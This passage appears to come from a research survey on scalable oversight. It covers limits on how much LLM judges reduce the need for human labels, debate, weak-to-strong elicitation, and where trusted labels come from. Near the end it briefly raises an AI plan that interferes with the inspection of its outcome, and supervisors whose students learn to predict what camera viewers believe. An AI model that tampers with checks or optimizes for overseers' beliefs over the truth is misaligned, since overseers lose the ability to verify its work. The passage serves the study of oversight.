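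Dorner and colleagues prove that, on tasks about as hard to judge as to do, a judge no more accurate than the model can reduce the number of true labels needed by at most half. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could at best reduce the number to a quarter. The limit applies to every unbiased method that uses a random sample of true labels and yes/no verdicts, whether the judge is a human or a language model. Elicitation falls under the first case because the student is supposed to become more accurate than its supervisor, which acts as the judge.

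Leaving out the correction is worse. If several models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, plus some it gets wrong, the most accurate model disagrees with the judge most often and gets the lowest score. Without further assumptions, even a judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can reliably rank two models only if they differ by more than 20 percentage points.

In tests on MMLU and a chatbot benchmark, a judge could rarely halve the number of true labels needed, and the reduction was often much smaller. The exceptions were strong models judging much weaker ones. Larger reductions are possible where judging an answer is much easier than producing it. An assumption about the judge can also replace some labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), for instance, builds the judge's rates of true and false positives into the estimate, which helps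 only if those rates are about right. Most methods fix in advance how they sample cases for people to label, but according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), newer ones use earlier answers to choose the next cases.

### Where trusted labels could come from

When no one can check a task at a glance, someone might still be able to check it with much more effort. Mallen and Belrose give the example of finding subtle security flaws in complex software. Experts could take longer or use AI assistants. Another method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. All of these methods assume that enough effort produces the right answer, and debate also assumes that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Mallen and Belrose cite experiments in which more persuasive debaters led to better decisions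 by judges whom the researchers had deliberately handicapped. Like the weak-to-strong experiments, these experiments need questions with known answers.

Easier questions are a second source of trusted labels, provided that what the student learns from them also holds for hard ones. But labels on easy questions aren't a random sample of the cases of interest, which both Li and Cai's formula and the correction for biased judges require. A judge that is 7 points too harsh on easy questions, for example, may be too lenient on hard ones.

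A model can extend a small set of expert labels to more cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a test suite of 54 code directories. Experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that, for most of the suite, its agreement figures measure agreement with that model. This approach assumes the model's errors on the 39 resemble its errors on the 15. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' trust function relies on a similar assumption.

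Existing reference answers aren't always trustworthy either, and having experts review them all would cost too much. Experts could use the merged votes of the labelling functions in *SALUS* to find the most suspicious answers, but an error that none of the functions can detect would remain in the "gold" answers.

Sometimes people can get the label from the outcome, for example by opening the vault after a plan has run to see whether the diamond is there. This works if they can inspect the outcome in time, if the plan hasn't interfered with the inspection, and if running a bad plan is an acceptable way to learn that it was bad.

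Each of these sources can have a consistent bias, and more labels from the same source won't remove it. Li and Cai point out that if trusted labels contain an unknown error that depends on the example, they reveal only the sum of the truth and that error. Suppose the people who label plans for the vault have seen only the camera's video. A developer who uses their labels to choose between supervisors will favour the ones whose students best predict what viewers believe.
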